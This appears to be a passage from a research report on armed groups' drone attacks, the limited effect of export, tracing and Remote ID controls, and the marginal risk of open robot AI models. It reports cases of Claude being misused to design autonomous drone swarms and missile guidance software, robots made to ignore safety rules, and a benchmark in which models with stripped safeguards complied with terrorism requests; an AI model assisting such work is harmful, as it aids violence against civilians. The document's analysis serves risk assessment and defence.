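DJI had created these limits voluntarily, so it could remove them without permission. A robot maker could do the same with a limit it built into its own software. A government that relies on such a limit for security would need to require it by law, which no major aviation regulator chose to do for drones.

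### Following serial numbers back to the shop

Investigators from Conflict Armament Research recorded the serial numbers of captured Islamic State quadcopters and used sales records to try to trace the buyers. Rassler's 2018 study gave early results for nine of the drones. In several cases, the drone had been bought in one country and activated in a second before the group flew it in Iraq or Syria, a pattern that no single seller could have seen.

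Someone bought one drone from an Indian website in August 2016. Its activation record from that November pointed to Britain, though the user may have disguised their location. Iraqi forces found the drone soon afterwards in Tal Afar, a town in northern Iraq. The supply chain could therefore get a drone from an ordinary online order to the battlefield in perhaps a few months.

The tracing also showed that the group bought from some of the same retailers over a long period. Police could have watched those retailers or intervened, but investigators learned of the pattern only after the sales had ended.

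Conflict Armament Research published a fuller account in December 2020, after what it describes as an 18-month investigation. Its teams had documented 28 quadcopters that Iraqi forces recovered between December 2016 and September 2019. They traced seven to distributors in Kuwait, Lebanon, Singapore, Turkey and Uzbekistan. They could name the next company in the supply chain for only two of the seven, and could not establish how any of them had reached the Islamic State.

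One of the two trails shows why. A distributor in Singapore sold the drone to a company in Dubai in August 2016, as part of a batch of 150. The Dubai company sold its drones one at a time through a small electronics shop. Customers paid cash, and the shop kept no record of who they were or the serial numbers of the drones they bought. The other trail led from Lebanon to an IT company in Baghdad, which denies buying any drones.

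Customs records were also of little help. When the manufacturer sent drones directly from Hong Kong to the Dubai company, its shipping papers listed them as "digital cameras". In May 2017 the United Arab Emirates began requiring owners to register each drone. This would have made the drones easier to trace through Dubai, but it came nine months after the sale and after the bombing had peaked.

Tracing therefore could not have prevented the 2017 attacks, because it needs a captured drone to start from and its fullest results appeared more than three years after the campaign. Conflict Armament Research thinks earlier work on the group's supply chains might have interrupted them, especially in 2015. But its argument rests mainly on the few traders near the Turkish border who handled other goods in bulk, and the quadcopter trade had no similar bottleneck.

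Better records could still make future traces faster. A chemical distributor in Istanbul began recording which batch each customer bought after the investigators contacted it. Rassler suggests that drone makers could mark drones and packaging to make them easier to trace. This would help most if small retailers also kept records, since the trail in Dubai ended at the shop.

### Whom can Remote ID deter?

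Remote ID requires a drone to broadcast its identity while it flies. DJI compares it to a licence plate. The American requirement took effect in early 2024. DJI argued that it was a better tool than geofencing because it helps authorities enforce the law without hindering responsible pilots.

DJI had built a similar system years earlier. In October 2017 it launched AeroScope, a receiver that police, airports and other authorities could use to pick up identification signals from DJI drones. The Islamic State's drone campaign had already shrunk by then, so AeroScope can't have caused the decline.

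Like a licence plate, Remote ID deters people who are afraid of being identified. A hobbyist who films too close to an airport may face a fine, and a smuggler who flies over a prison may go to jail, so both have a reason to stop if they think someone is monitoring the signal.

An insurgent in northern Mali has little reason to worry about being traced through a drone. No local police officer will look up its owner, and the purchase may be in the name of a shop customer in another country. Groups also build some of their own drones, which have no identifier unless the builder adds one. Soldiers under attack usually know who is attacking them, so they can learn little from a serial number in time to use it.

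The rule is more promising against small cells and people acting alone in countries with working police forces. Some of them use ordinary drones to observe targets, and an unexpected signal near a military base could give the police a lead. But detection works only where someone has installed a receiver. Rassler makes the same point about counter-drone systems in general, since attackers can look for places that have none.

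DJI argues for Remote ID on the grounds of aviation and ordinary law enforcement, and gives no example involving an armed group. The most likely benefit of Remote ID is that it would help identify who was responsible after an incident, but only if the attacker used a compliant drone that could be traced to a real person.

### Export licences and import bans

China makes most consumer drones and many of their parts, so its export rules could in principle reach more armed groups than any other country's. The government announced revised rules on 19 October 2026 that took effect on 18 November. Exporters now need a licence for drones, engines, autopilots and some related technology with specified characteristics, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). The rules also cover software, according to DIGITIMES's *China tightens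 drone export controls, extending restrictions to critical components, technologies* (2026).

The Chinese government says its drone export controls protect national security and help meet its obligations to prevent the spread of weapons. The controls are not a general ban, and officials say they will approve applications that meet the requirements. Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, reports that the changes tighten controls on some higher-risk items but make it easier to export products that have become common in civilian use.

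That second change matters because armed groups mostly use common products. A typical camera quadcopter flies for well under an hour, far less than the three-hour flight time in Chen's headline. The rules may do more to restrict larger drones and specialised parts, which a group would need for longer-range attacks.

The Dubai case illustrates another weakness of licensing. An export licence lets officials check the foreign company that buys from the manufacturer. In this case, that company was an established distributor in Singapore, which an official would have had little reason to refuse. The drone was probably sold at least twice more before it reached the Islamic State. A licence would have stopped it only if officials had also required each reseller to check its own customers.

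The autopilot rule has a similar problem. It can limit exports of Chinese autopilots that meet its criteria, but free autopilot software such as ArduPilot is already on computers all over the world.

The new rules had been in force for less than three weeks by early December 2026, too short a time to look for an effect. The best evidence about trade restrictions is the retired Colombian major's account of armed groups turning to homemade drones as legal imports became harder. If that account is right, the restrictions changed how the groups got drones and may have made them spend more money and effort, but drone attacks in Colombia still nearly doubled in a year. Attacks might have risen even faster if importing had stayed easy, but nobody has a comparison that would show whether they would have.

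There is better reason to expect controls to have some effect in the Sahel, where armed groups are short of drones. A restriction that made each drone harder to replace could further reduce the scale of attacks there, but only if it covered ordinary quadcopters and reached the local markets and smugglers who supply these groups.

Other recent trade rules have little to do with armed groups. On 5 August 2026, China began strict case-by-case reviews of drone exports to the United States (Xinhua, *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S*, 2026). The United States had already been restricting Chinese drones for years, starting with a ban on military purchases in 2019.

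The American limits have since become much broader. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves devices that use radio, keeps a list of equipment it considers a security risk, and being listed effectively bans new models from sale. By January 2026 the FCC had acted against foreign-made drones in general, and ASIS's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States* reports that an industry group was surprised the action was not narrower. Around March the FCC granted its first exceptions, time-limited approvals for four systems, according to the trade site DroneLife.

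The American debate is about Chinese influence and the survival of domestic manufacturers. A US import ban doesn't remove drones from shops in Dubai or Bamako. It might make new Chinese models slightly harder to buy in the United States, but older models and other brands would remain available.

### When a seller or customs officer noticed

The clearest cases of a control working involve neither software nor new laws. In July 2015 the Islamic State's buyer ordered ten test kits for rocket flight computers for delivery to Şanlıurfa. Turkish authorities held the parcel and returned it to the seller, according to court evidence that Rassler cites.

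Suspicious suppliers may have done more than controls to stop the group. It used a front company to hire contractors in North America and Asia for its automated anti-aircraft project. The company first said the system would follow weather balloons, and later said it would monitor farmland. Conflict Armament Research understands that some suppliers became suspicious and ended their contracts early. It has no evidence that the group ever finished the system.

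We can't be sure the suppliers' withdrawal caused the project to fail, since it was ambitious and might have failed anyway. But the withdrawal is still the best available example of a control that may have kept the Islamic State from gaining a capability. The group needed unusual skills from a few companies, and those companies had enough contact with the customer to notice that its story didn't make sense.

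### How the controls compare

The table ranks the controls by the strength of the evidence that they affected armed groups, with the strongest first. The order is a judgement, and the differences in the lower half are small.

| Control | Delay or prevention | Reduced scale | Better attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks by sellers and customs | Some evidence, for specialised projects | Little sign of it for quadcopters | Odd orders can expose a network |
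| Serial-number tracing | None in 2017, because results came too late | None known | Good evidence, but the trail usually ended before the final buyer |
| Import limits in Colombia | None known | Groups reportedly turned to making drones, and attacks still rose | None known |
| DJI's zones over Iraq and Syria | None, because attacks had already begun | Possible but unmeasured | None known |
| Remote ID | None known | None known | Plausible where police can use it |
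| China's rules of November 2026 | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |
| US limits on foreign drones | None expected | None expected | None expected |

Seller checks rank first because there are a few documented cases in which a parcel didn't arrive or a contractor pulled out. Those cases involved rocket electronics and tracking systems, not the quadcopters that dropped most of the bombs. Tracing ranks second because investigators learned about the supply chain from it, though it had no effect on the campaign they were investigating.

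The Colombian import limits rank above geofencing because someone with relevant experience says the limits changed the groups' behaviour. That is thin evidence, but there is nothing comparable for geofencing. Given DJI's share of the market, geofencing could have had a larger effect than any other control in the table, but it could also have had almost no effect.

The Islamic State's purchases help explain the order. To buy unusual items, the group had to deal with suppliers who might ask questions, but its quadcopter purchases looked like any hobbyist's.

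## Have armed groups used autonomous drones or ground robots?

A person steered nearly all the drones in the attacks described so far. No non-state armed group is publicly confirmed to have attacked with a machine that chose its own target. A few cases come close, but they are easy to misread because people call very different machines "autonomous".

A remote-controlled machine follows an operator's commands in real time, while a pre-programmed one follows a route set before launch, as hobbyists' aircraft have done for years. The International Committee of the Red Cross describes an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after someone activates it. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case, reprints this description alongside older examples that arguably fit it. Israel's Harpy, developed in the 1980s, circles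 an area and dives on any air-defence radar it detects, so autonomy in this sense doesn't require modern AI.

| Case | Who made the machine | Did a state supply it? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicles in Syria and Iraq, before 2018 | Probably the fighters themselves | None known | Documented, but remote-controlled |
| Houthi boat attack, January 2017 | Not established | Iran backs the Houthis, but its part in this boat is unclear | Documented, but not shown to be autonomous |
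| Houthi long-range drones | The Houthis and foreign suppliers | Partly, Iran | Documented, but probably flying set routes |
| Kargu-2 drones in Libya, 2020 | STM, a Turkish state-owned company | Yes, Turkey | Disputed |
| Drone swarm designed in Russia | A freelance team | No, in Anthropic's judgement | Documented as a design only |
| AI guidance from the Ukraine war in an armed group's drones | Not applicable | Possibly, through a sponsor | Predicted |
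| Attack with a commercial robot dog or humanoid | Not applicable | Not applicable | Predicted |

### Ground vehicles and boats

Rassler wrote in 2018 that fighters in Syria and Iraq had experimented with remotely controlled vehicles and small robots for nearly a decade. He cited a January 2016 Sky News report on an Islamic State weapons laboratory. If his dating is right, armed groups in the region were trying out ground machines several years before the Islamic State bought its first drone parts. They went on to use drones, rather than ground machines, in large numbers.

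Rassler's example at sea is a January 2017 attack in which the Houthis reportedly sent an armed drone boat against a Saudi warship and killed two sailors. He calls the Houthis Iranian-backed but doesn't say who built the boat. The group later used such boats against merchant ships, and in June 2024 one hit the cargo ship Tutor in the Red Sea, which sank within days. An operator can steer a boat by remote control, so neither attack is evidence that a boat found its own target.

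The supply of Houthi weapons in general is better documented. A 2026 study by Conflict Armament Research examined weapons intercepted on their way to the group. The missiles all had Iranian names, but only 5% of the 800 components documented came from Iran, and the rest came from 16 other countries and territories (The National (2026)). XCEPT, a research programme on conflict, finds that the Houthis now make many of their systems inside Yemen from smuggled and imported parts. The two findings are compatible if Iran provides designs and some complete weapons while the Houthis assemble others themselves.

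XCEPT also reports that the Houthis have fired drones and missiles at targets up to 2,600 kilometres away. A pilot can't steer a drone over such distances with an ordinary radio link, so long-range drones normally follow a route set in advance. The Houthis are therefore probably the clearest example of an armed group attacking with drones that have no pilot, although people still chose the destinations.

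### The disputed case in Libya

The best-known claim that a machine chose its own target comes from Libya's civil war. In March 2020, forces of the UN-backed government drove back the army of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops and convoys. It said these weapons systems were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

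Even if this is true, it isn't a case of an armed group acquiring autonomous weapons by itself. The side that used the Kargu-2 was fighting for an internationally recognised government. The Turkish state owns the drone's maker, STM, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021), and the UN panel lists Turkey as responsible for the transfer.

The panel described how the drones were set up, but did not establish that they attacked anyone without an operator. A pilot can also fly the Kargu-2 manually. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought the report "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could work autonomously but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". Another expert, quoted by NPR (2021), doubted that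 the drone had caused any casualties. STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

In the full passage of the UN report, which Rešlová reprints, "significant casualties" seems to refer to Haftar's air-defence systems, though an article in The Verge took it to mean his troops. The fighting also involved howitzers and rocket launchers, so it would be hard to attribute any particular death to the Kargu-2. Better evidence may never appear, because the drone looks the same whether or not someone is steering it, as Kallenborn pointed out.

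### Has AI guidance spread from the war in Ukraine?

Russia appears to have used a more autonomous drone than any documented in Libya. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe that soldiers programmed its approximate destination and that AI chose the final target (NTB's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*). The drone carried an NVIDIA minicomputer, which is not officially sold in Russia but is available from resellers, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). An armed group could probably buy the same computer, but it would still need the software and a compatible drone.

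Reuters' *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics* (2026) describes piloting methods that insurgents have taken from the war in Ukraine, which don't require AI guidance. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke found no clear evidence that the Islamic State had used fully autonomous drones or carried out AI-enabled attacks. They also consider JNIM's suspected use of open AI models unproven. Islamic State supporters had discussed using chatbots to write drone software, but the conversations the two researchers saw contained proposals and no code.

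In the closest documented case, a freelance team in Russia used Anthropic's Claude to design an autonomous swarm of first-person-view drones, drawing on battlefield footage from Ukraine, according to GNET's *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026). GNET describes no flight or attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic judged that the team was not part of the Russian state. The case shows that people outside a government were working on autonomous drone swarms, but the team may have hoped to sell its work to an army, which would make the case weak evidence about insurgents.

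Another case in Anthropic's report involves a cell in Houthi-held Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for missiles. GNET presents this as a non-state group replacing an engineering team with AI, but El Deeb (2026), in *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI*, reports that the users tested a guided rocket, which failed, and never fielded a working device. Anthropic knew about the failure because the users asked Claude what had gone wrong. The company did not identify them, and a Houthi official called it "unreasonable and illogical" that the group would rely on open sources for its weapons. AI helped the users write software, but they still had to test it on real hardware.

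Armed groups could get autonomous drones or robots more quickly through a state sponsor. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage point out that state-backed groups such as Hezbollah and Hamas were the first non-state groups to use drones. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, expects Iran to benefit from Russia's advances in AI-enabled drones. Iran could then pass some of that technology to the Houthis, though there is no public evidence that it has.

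Groups without a sponsor might adapt free software instead. Broekaert and Clarke expect some Islamic State branches to try AI-assisted navigation on commercial drones, but think simple piloted drones may remain more efficient. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, expects attacks with AI-enabled weapons within a few years, most likely using drones. He argues that terrorists can use less capable open models because many of them accept a level of inaccuracy that most armies would not. Fishman co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers, and he discloses this commercial interest. Even if he is right, a group that already has pilots may gain little from a crude autonomous system.

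### Robot dogs and humanoids

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, list the malicious use of commercially available four-legged robots as an immediate risk. They base this on experiments in which researchers got AI-controlled robots to ignore their safety rules. The experiments show that the safeguards can fail, but they aren't evidence that an armed group has used such a robot or wants to.

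No attack by an armed group using a commercial legged or humanoid robot is widely known. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because groups tend to hide their trials and failures. A successful attack would probably become known quickly, since the footage would make striking propaganda. A failed one might become known only if soldiers or police recovered the robot and traced its serial number, or if a court case followed.

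Even then, investigators would have to establish whether the robot had acted on its own. In the Zaporizhzhia case, they had wreckage to examine. Kateryna Bondar, an AI researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the NVIDIA chips the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with AI. Investigators can't prove from chips alone what software was running, so they would ideally recover the robot's stored data too.

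The Yemen case came to light differently, because the users had accounts with Anthropic and their requests passed through its servers. A group running an open robot model on its own computer would leave no such record, so misuse of an open robot model might be the hardest of all the cases here to detect before an attack.

### How Rassler's forecast turned out

In July 2018 Rassler predicted that armed groups would use more drones at once and would use drones on land and at sea. But he thought people were steering the Islamic State's massed drones remotely, and he knew of no case in which the group had used autonomous or pre-programmed ones.

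The prediction about numbers has come true, but on a smaller scale than the word "swarm" suggests. If the roughly 25 drones at Gao airport in March 2026 were split evenly between the two waves, each wave was about as large as the dozen drones seen together over Mosul nine years earlier. Lyammouri estimates that the attack involved 18 pilots, which would allow roughly one for each drone in a wave. Autonomy could make the biggest difference to the number of drones a group can fly at once, because without it, flying many more drones requires training many more pilots.

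Groups have also learned to combine drones with other forces. In October 2025, ISWAP attacked four Nigerian positions at the same time, and armed drones played a key role, according to ADF's *Drone Terror Rising* (2026). The attackers killed five soldiers and burned a base. Although the drones made the assault more complex, Nigerian troops drove the attackers back and killed 50 fighters.

Rassler's warning about the sea proved right, but the best-known attacks come from the Houthis, who have a coastline on a busy shipping route and a state backer. His warning about land has held up worst. Fighters were already experimenting with ground machines when he wrote, but eight years later no group has carried out a ground campaign comparable to the Islamic State's drone bombing or the drone attacks in Colombia.

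### Why ground robots lagged behind

Price was probably the most obvious obstacle to using ground robots. In 2016 a complete quadcopter cost less than $1,000. Remote-controlled cars were also cheap, but they could not cross rubble or carry much. A robot that could handle rough ground cost far more. Boston Dynamics charged $74,500 for its four-legged Spot in 2020.

Terrain, speed and range also favoured aircraft over ground robots. A quadcopter flies over walls, ditches and wrecked cars that can stop a small ground robot. At 60 kilometres an hour, it covers a kilometre in one minute, while a ground robot at a walking pace of 6 kilometres an hour takes ten. Rassler gives the radio range of one popular quadcopter as over three miles. Buildings and hills block radio signals near the ground, so an operator may lose contact with a ground robot only a few streets away.

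Consumer drones also sold in the millions, which made spare parts easy to find and individual purchases hard to notice. Few people owned a capable ground robot, so armed groups had fewer machines to buy second-hand and fewer hobbyists to learn from.

Armed groups also had less need for ground robots than for drones. The Islamic State already attacked with vehicles full of explosives. Broekaert and Clarke describe how it improved these vehicles through trial and error until it lost many of its skilled engineers. The group had people willing to die driving them, and a robot would have done much the same job. Drones let the group watch and attack from the air, which it could not do before.

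Price is the obstacle shrinking fastest in 2026. Unitree was selling a basic four-legged robot for about $1,600 in 2023 and announced a humanoid for about $5,900 in 2025. Legged robots are also getting better at stairs and uneven ground, so terrain is becoming less of a problem. Sales are rising too, though from a low base compared with consumer drones.

Range could become less of a problem if robots learn to navigate on their own, because they would no longer need constant radio contact. But most open robot models handle objects rather than navigate outdoors, and limited battery life would still keep a small robot close to where it started. Speed has changed least. Cheap legged robots remain much slower than quadcopters, so a group that can already fly drones has little reason to switch.

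## What would an open robot model add to what armed groups can already do?

Armed groups already carry out hundreds of drone attacks a year, and people steer nearly all of the aircraft. An open robot model would add to the danger only if it let a group do something new, or do the same things sooner, more often or with fewer people. Researchers call the risk that a release adds, beyond what people could already do with existing tools, its marginal risk.

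In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk, with text and image models in mind. In the first of two examples, they judged the added risk low for software that finds security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders can use them too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models let people with no expertise make these images on an ordinary laptop and there were already many victims.

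Several of the authors worked for companies that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which is a reason for some caution, although their six steps produced one low estimate and one high one. They also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, mostly because these had not compared the new risk with the old one.

### The six steps, applied to robots

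An armed group might use a robot model to fly aircraft without a trained pilot for each one, to operate a ground robot, or to do manual work in a workshop. Workshop tasks are closest to what today's open models do well, but armed groups rarely lack people for manual work. A model could help them most with flying, but few open models are built for it.

The risk is already high without open models. Armed groups in Colombia average more than one drone attack a day. Free autopilot software has been able to fly a drone along a set route for over a decade, so a robot model adds little where a set route is enough. Its advantage would be the ability to react to what the camera sees.

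Third, a model running on the drone itself would make armies' jammers less effective. Jammers cut the radio link between a pilot and a drone, and the model wouldn't need that link. Guns, physical barriers and arrests of suppliers would work as well as before.

The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models add to the risk. No armed group is publicly known to have used an open robot model, so there is no record of victims like the one Kapoor and colleagues had for fake images. A fake image is itself the harm, so an abuser needs only a laptop, whereas a robot model does nothing without a machine to control.

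Kapoor and colleagues recommend comparing an open model with closed ones as well. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a good basis for this comparison. In the study, GPT-6 Astra directly controlled simulated robot arms on the 42 RoboDojo tasks, without any robot training for the purpose. It succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts, more than any of the 40 robot models on the public leaderboard. Astra was given written descriptions of each task, which the robot models did not get, and this may explain part of its lead.

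Astra, a closed general-purpose model, already does better on average than Xiaomi's open robot model, which scored 13.9%. Astra did best on tasks that depend on understanding a request. On tasks that need precision, it succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 18.8% for Xiaomi's model, and it did badly with moving objects. An open robot model therefore adds dexterity and speed, and lets an armed group use it without the developer seeing how.

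The fifth step is to ask how easily people could defend themselves against the new risk. Small ground robots are slow and visible, and an ordinary wall or locked door stops most of them, whether a person or a model is steering. Fishman recommends that likely targets adopt electronic countermeasures and discreet physical barriers. The barriers would still work against machines that need no radio link, but jamming would not.

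The last step is to state the assumptions, the most important of which is that open models will continue to be made mainly for handling objects indoors. If a developer releases one that steers many kinds of vehicle outdoors, most of the estimates below will be too low. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't identify threats nobody has thought of and doesn't compare the risk of a release with its benefits.

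### One month out of eleven

Mali's separatists provide the best-documented timetable for estimating how much time a model could save. Their course lasted 30 days, and their drone unit first fought about ten months later. A model that replaced the entire course would have saved the group at most one month of roughly eleven, or about 9%, because the group would still have needed the ten months of practice.

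This estimate assumes that the group needed those ten months for practice. If it was instead waiting for equipment or a good opportunity, a model might have saved no time. The estimate also assumes that the model would have done only what the course did. A model that flew the aircraft itself would have removed much of the need for practice and saved far more than a month.

Such a model could also let a few operators run many machines. Lyammouri estimated that the attack on Gao airport took 18 pilots, about 8,600 hours of training and 180 practice drones. Suppose, for illustration, that software let one person supervise six drones. Three operators could then have done the work of 18. If each needed as much training as before, the group would have needed only about 1,430 hours of training and 30 practice drones in total.

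That would save 150 drones, six times as many as the separatists sent to Gao. So even a group with enough pilots but too few aircraft could benefit, because it would lose fewer aircraft in training. The calculation leaves out the drones a group would crash while testing the software, which could be many. None of the open models released in late 2026 has been shown to do anything like this.

A robot model could save more time for a group that has no teacher. A perfect substitute for ISWAP's foreign trainers might have saved the group most of the 20 months or more that it waited before its first known armed drone attack. But the trainers also helped ISWAP acquire and assemble its drones, and a robot model can do neither.

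### Three tasks in a row

A useful job usually consists of several tasks, and one failure can ruin the whole job. Praxis-1, Runway's open model, succeeds in 46.2% of its attempts on RoboLab-120. If a job needs three such tasks in a row, the chance that all three succeed is about 10% (0.462³). Praxis-1 scores 80% on the easier SimplerEnv tests, and at that rate the chance is about 51%.

The table extends the calculation to two other models on NVIDIA's leaderboard. The weakest is π0.5, and the strongest is AMP1, in which a general AI agent directs the robot.

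| Success per task | Three in a row | Three in a row, with a second try at each task | Average number of attempts for one success, without second tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.0% (π0.5) | 2% | 11% | 46 |
| 46.2% (Praxis-1) | 10% | 36% | 10 |
| 80.0% (Praxis-1, easier tests) | 51% | 88% | 2 |
| 86.0% (AMP1) | 64% | 94% | 1.6 |

These figures hold only if the three tasks are equally difficult and success at one doesn't affect the others, and neither is quite true. A badly mounted camera can spoil all three tasks, so successes and failures tend to come together. That raises the chance of three successes in a row above 10%, though never above 46%. Mistakes that carry over from one task to the next lower that chance, for example when the robot leaves an object out of reach. The scores also come from a simulated tabletop, and success rates outdoors would probably be lower.

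An attacker may accept a 10% chance of success if failures are cheap. Suppose every attempt, successful or not, costs the group one humanoid at about $5,900, the price Unitree announced in 2025. One success would then cost about $60,000 on average. At 80% per task, it would cost about $12,000. A quadcopter costs less than $1,000. This comparison favors drones because it ignores their misses, but at today's prices a robot would still have to be very reliable to compete.

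According to Fishman, states fear wasting an expensive system and fear the political and moral consequences of a mistake. Both matter less to terrorists, he argues, because they often attack civilians and use cheap munitions. JNIM's record supports part of his argument, since the group continued its drone attacks after neither bomb in the first one exploded.

But Fishman also notes that many groups calibrate their violence. A movement that wants to govern the people it lives among has good reason not to kill them at random. If a robot fails, investigators may also be able to examine its serial number and computer. Groups that deliberately attack civilians and have machines to spare are therefore likely to be the most tolerant of failure.

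### Reasons for concern

The strongest reason to expect more misuse is that robot models are getting easier to fit to new machines. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) argues that open models that work on many kinds of robot are becoming "misuse-ready", because a malicious user needs less engineering to apply them. Righetti, a roboticist, and Boulanin, who works on arms control, both want robotics research to remain largely open.

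Recent experiments support the technical part of their argument. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a model that was trained only in simulation and then connected to a two-armed robot it had never controlled. It succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, compared with none before that training. The tasks were simple, such as lifting an object by 10 centimetres or pushing three blocks into a row, and the model had already been trained on similar ones with a different simulated robot. Still, it needed no recordings from the new robot. Collecting such recordings used to be one of the main burdens of adapting a model.

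Developers are also publishing more of what people need to adapt these models. In May 2026 the American research institute Ai2 released the fine-tuning code and all the training data for its open robot model, so that "anyone can now adapt MolmoAct 2 to new hardware". Ai2's *MolmoAct 2* (2026) reports more than 400,000 downloads within weeks. This is a count of file downloads, not people, and almost all of the downloaders will have had ordinary reasons.

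Results across a wider range of robots are less impressive, and no software can yet reliably control whatever robot it is given. *RobotWorld* (2026) tested general AI agents on 84 tasks with a wide variety of robots. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, completed 16, and all the models failed the same 63 tasks. Each model had only one attempt per task, so the ranking is rough, but an 81% failure rate is high enough to show that even the best agent was unreliable.

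The engineer who adapts the model may be easier to replace than the pilot. In August 2025, Anthropic tested this by dividing eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asking them to program a commercial robot dog to fetch a beach ball. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with access to Claude took about half as long as the team without it. At the time, Claude could not do the work alone; it got stuck connecting to the robot.

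Within a year, a newer version could do most of this work alone. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 repeated the programming tasks while a researcher only plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved commands. It connected to the robot dog's sensors, wrote a control program, tracked the dog's position and detected the ball in about 12 minutes on average, compared with 264 minutes for the faster human team. Anthropic was testing its own product and ran few trials, but small details of the method couldn't explain a gap that large.

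This matters because a group without an engineer can't connect software to hardware. But in the experiment, Claude could position the dog behind the ball and still couldn't push the ball accurately to its target. None of the tasks involved the low-level control that keeps a robot on its feet, which the manufacturer had already supplied. Claude is also a closed model, so Anthropic could have cut off a suspicious user.

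Fishman expects AI to turn "non-engineers into builders", and thinks this will change violence as much as any improvement at the top end. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, likewise argues that lack of ability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motive. If both are right, even modest help with the technical work could lead to more attacks. For drones, though, the most important missing abilities were often practical, such as flying, maintenance and organisation, and a coding agent helps least with those.

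Coding agents also complicate the case against open robot models. If a general AI agent can program a robot by itself, as the best system on NVIDIA's leaderboard already does, an armed group could get much of the same help from it as from a robot model. Withholding the weights of robot models would then do little to reduce the risk.

### Reasons for doubt

Sceptics such as Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* that terrorists take up new communication technology early but usually attack with whatever is cheap, reliable and easy to get. President Obama warned in 2009 that al-Qaeda wanted to launch cyberattacks. Seventeen years later, nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, while terrorists have killed many people with knives and vehicles.

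Glazzard and his colleagues conclude that generative AI makes some existing activities more efficient but has not yet given terrorists new abilities. They also note that only 13% of people in Chad used the internet in 2025. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly describes the expected effect of AI as "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Both works are mainly about chatbots and propaganda tools, so they apply to robots only by analogy.

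The analogy is good as long as robots remain expensive and hard to use, but consumer drones show how quickly that can change. A self-stabilizing quadcopter would have been exotic in 2005, but by 2016 it was the kind of cheap, proven tool that Glazzard and his colleagues say terrorists prefer. Their argument is therefore more reliable for the next year or two than for the next ten years.

The drone record supports the sceptics more directly. The main limit on armed groups was often access to territory, aircraft, explosives or helpers, and an open model supplies none of these.

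Broekaert and Clarke describe four stages in how armed groups typically adopt a technology: clumsy experiments, a long period of refinement, a breakthrough, and then a contest with the authorities. By their account, refinement depends on people who stay long enough to learn from mistakes, as the Islamic State found when it lost the engineers behind its vehicle bombs. The most underrated advantage of a downloaded model for an armed group may be that it still works after the person who installed it dies, although the group would still lose that person's practical knowledge of how to keep the robot working.

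Righetti and Boulanin, who take the danger seriously, also note that even skilled people struggle to reuse code that lacks proper testing and documentation. This is becoming less of an obstacle, since popular projects now provide both, and a coding agent can often work out the rest.

### Chatbots as instructors

Much of the public debate about AI and terrorism is about chatbots, and its findings don't automatically apply to robots. A chatbot is more like the trainers who visited ISWAP, because it explains a task that the user still has to learn to do. A robot model would take the trainee's place by performing the task, but it can't teach anyone or explain why the machine failed.

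People already use chatbots for violent purposes. Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit that works with technology companies, has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI helped with terrorism or mass violence, linked to more than 70 deaths. The cases don't show how many of the attacks would have failed, or never happened, without a chatbot.

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published the first benchmark of how AI models respond to requests for help with terrorism, in *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026). It put almost 2,500 single questions to 27 leading models and graded the answers. About a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they began with a refusal or a warning and then answered.

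Models refused about 80% of the questions on explosives, but only about a third of those on some other weapons. They complied with 17% to 42% of requests, depending on the purpose the user stated. Two open models whose safeguards other people had removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The other open models were not consistently worse than closed ones. All the questions were in English, with no follow-up, and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse the organisation has identified. It therefore describes its results as a minimum.

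The benchmark measures what models will write, and nobody tested whether a person could carry out the advice. Its results apply only slightly to robot models, which turn instructions such as "pick up the box" into movements instead of giving advice that an examiner could grade. The movements are the same whether the box contains shoes or a bomb. A model that sees only a closed box has no basis for refusing, so a high refusal rate in a similar test for robots would mean very little.

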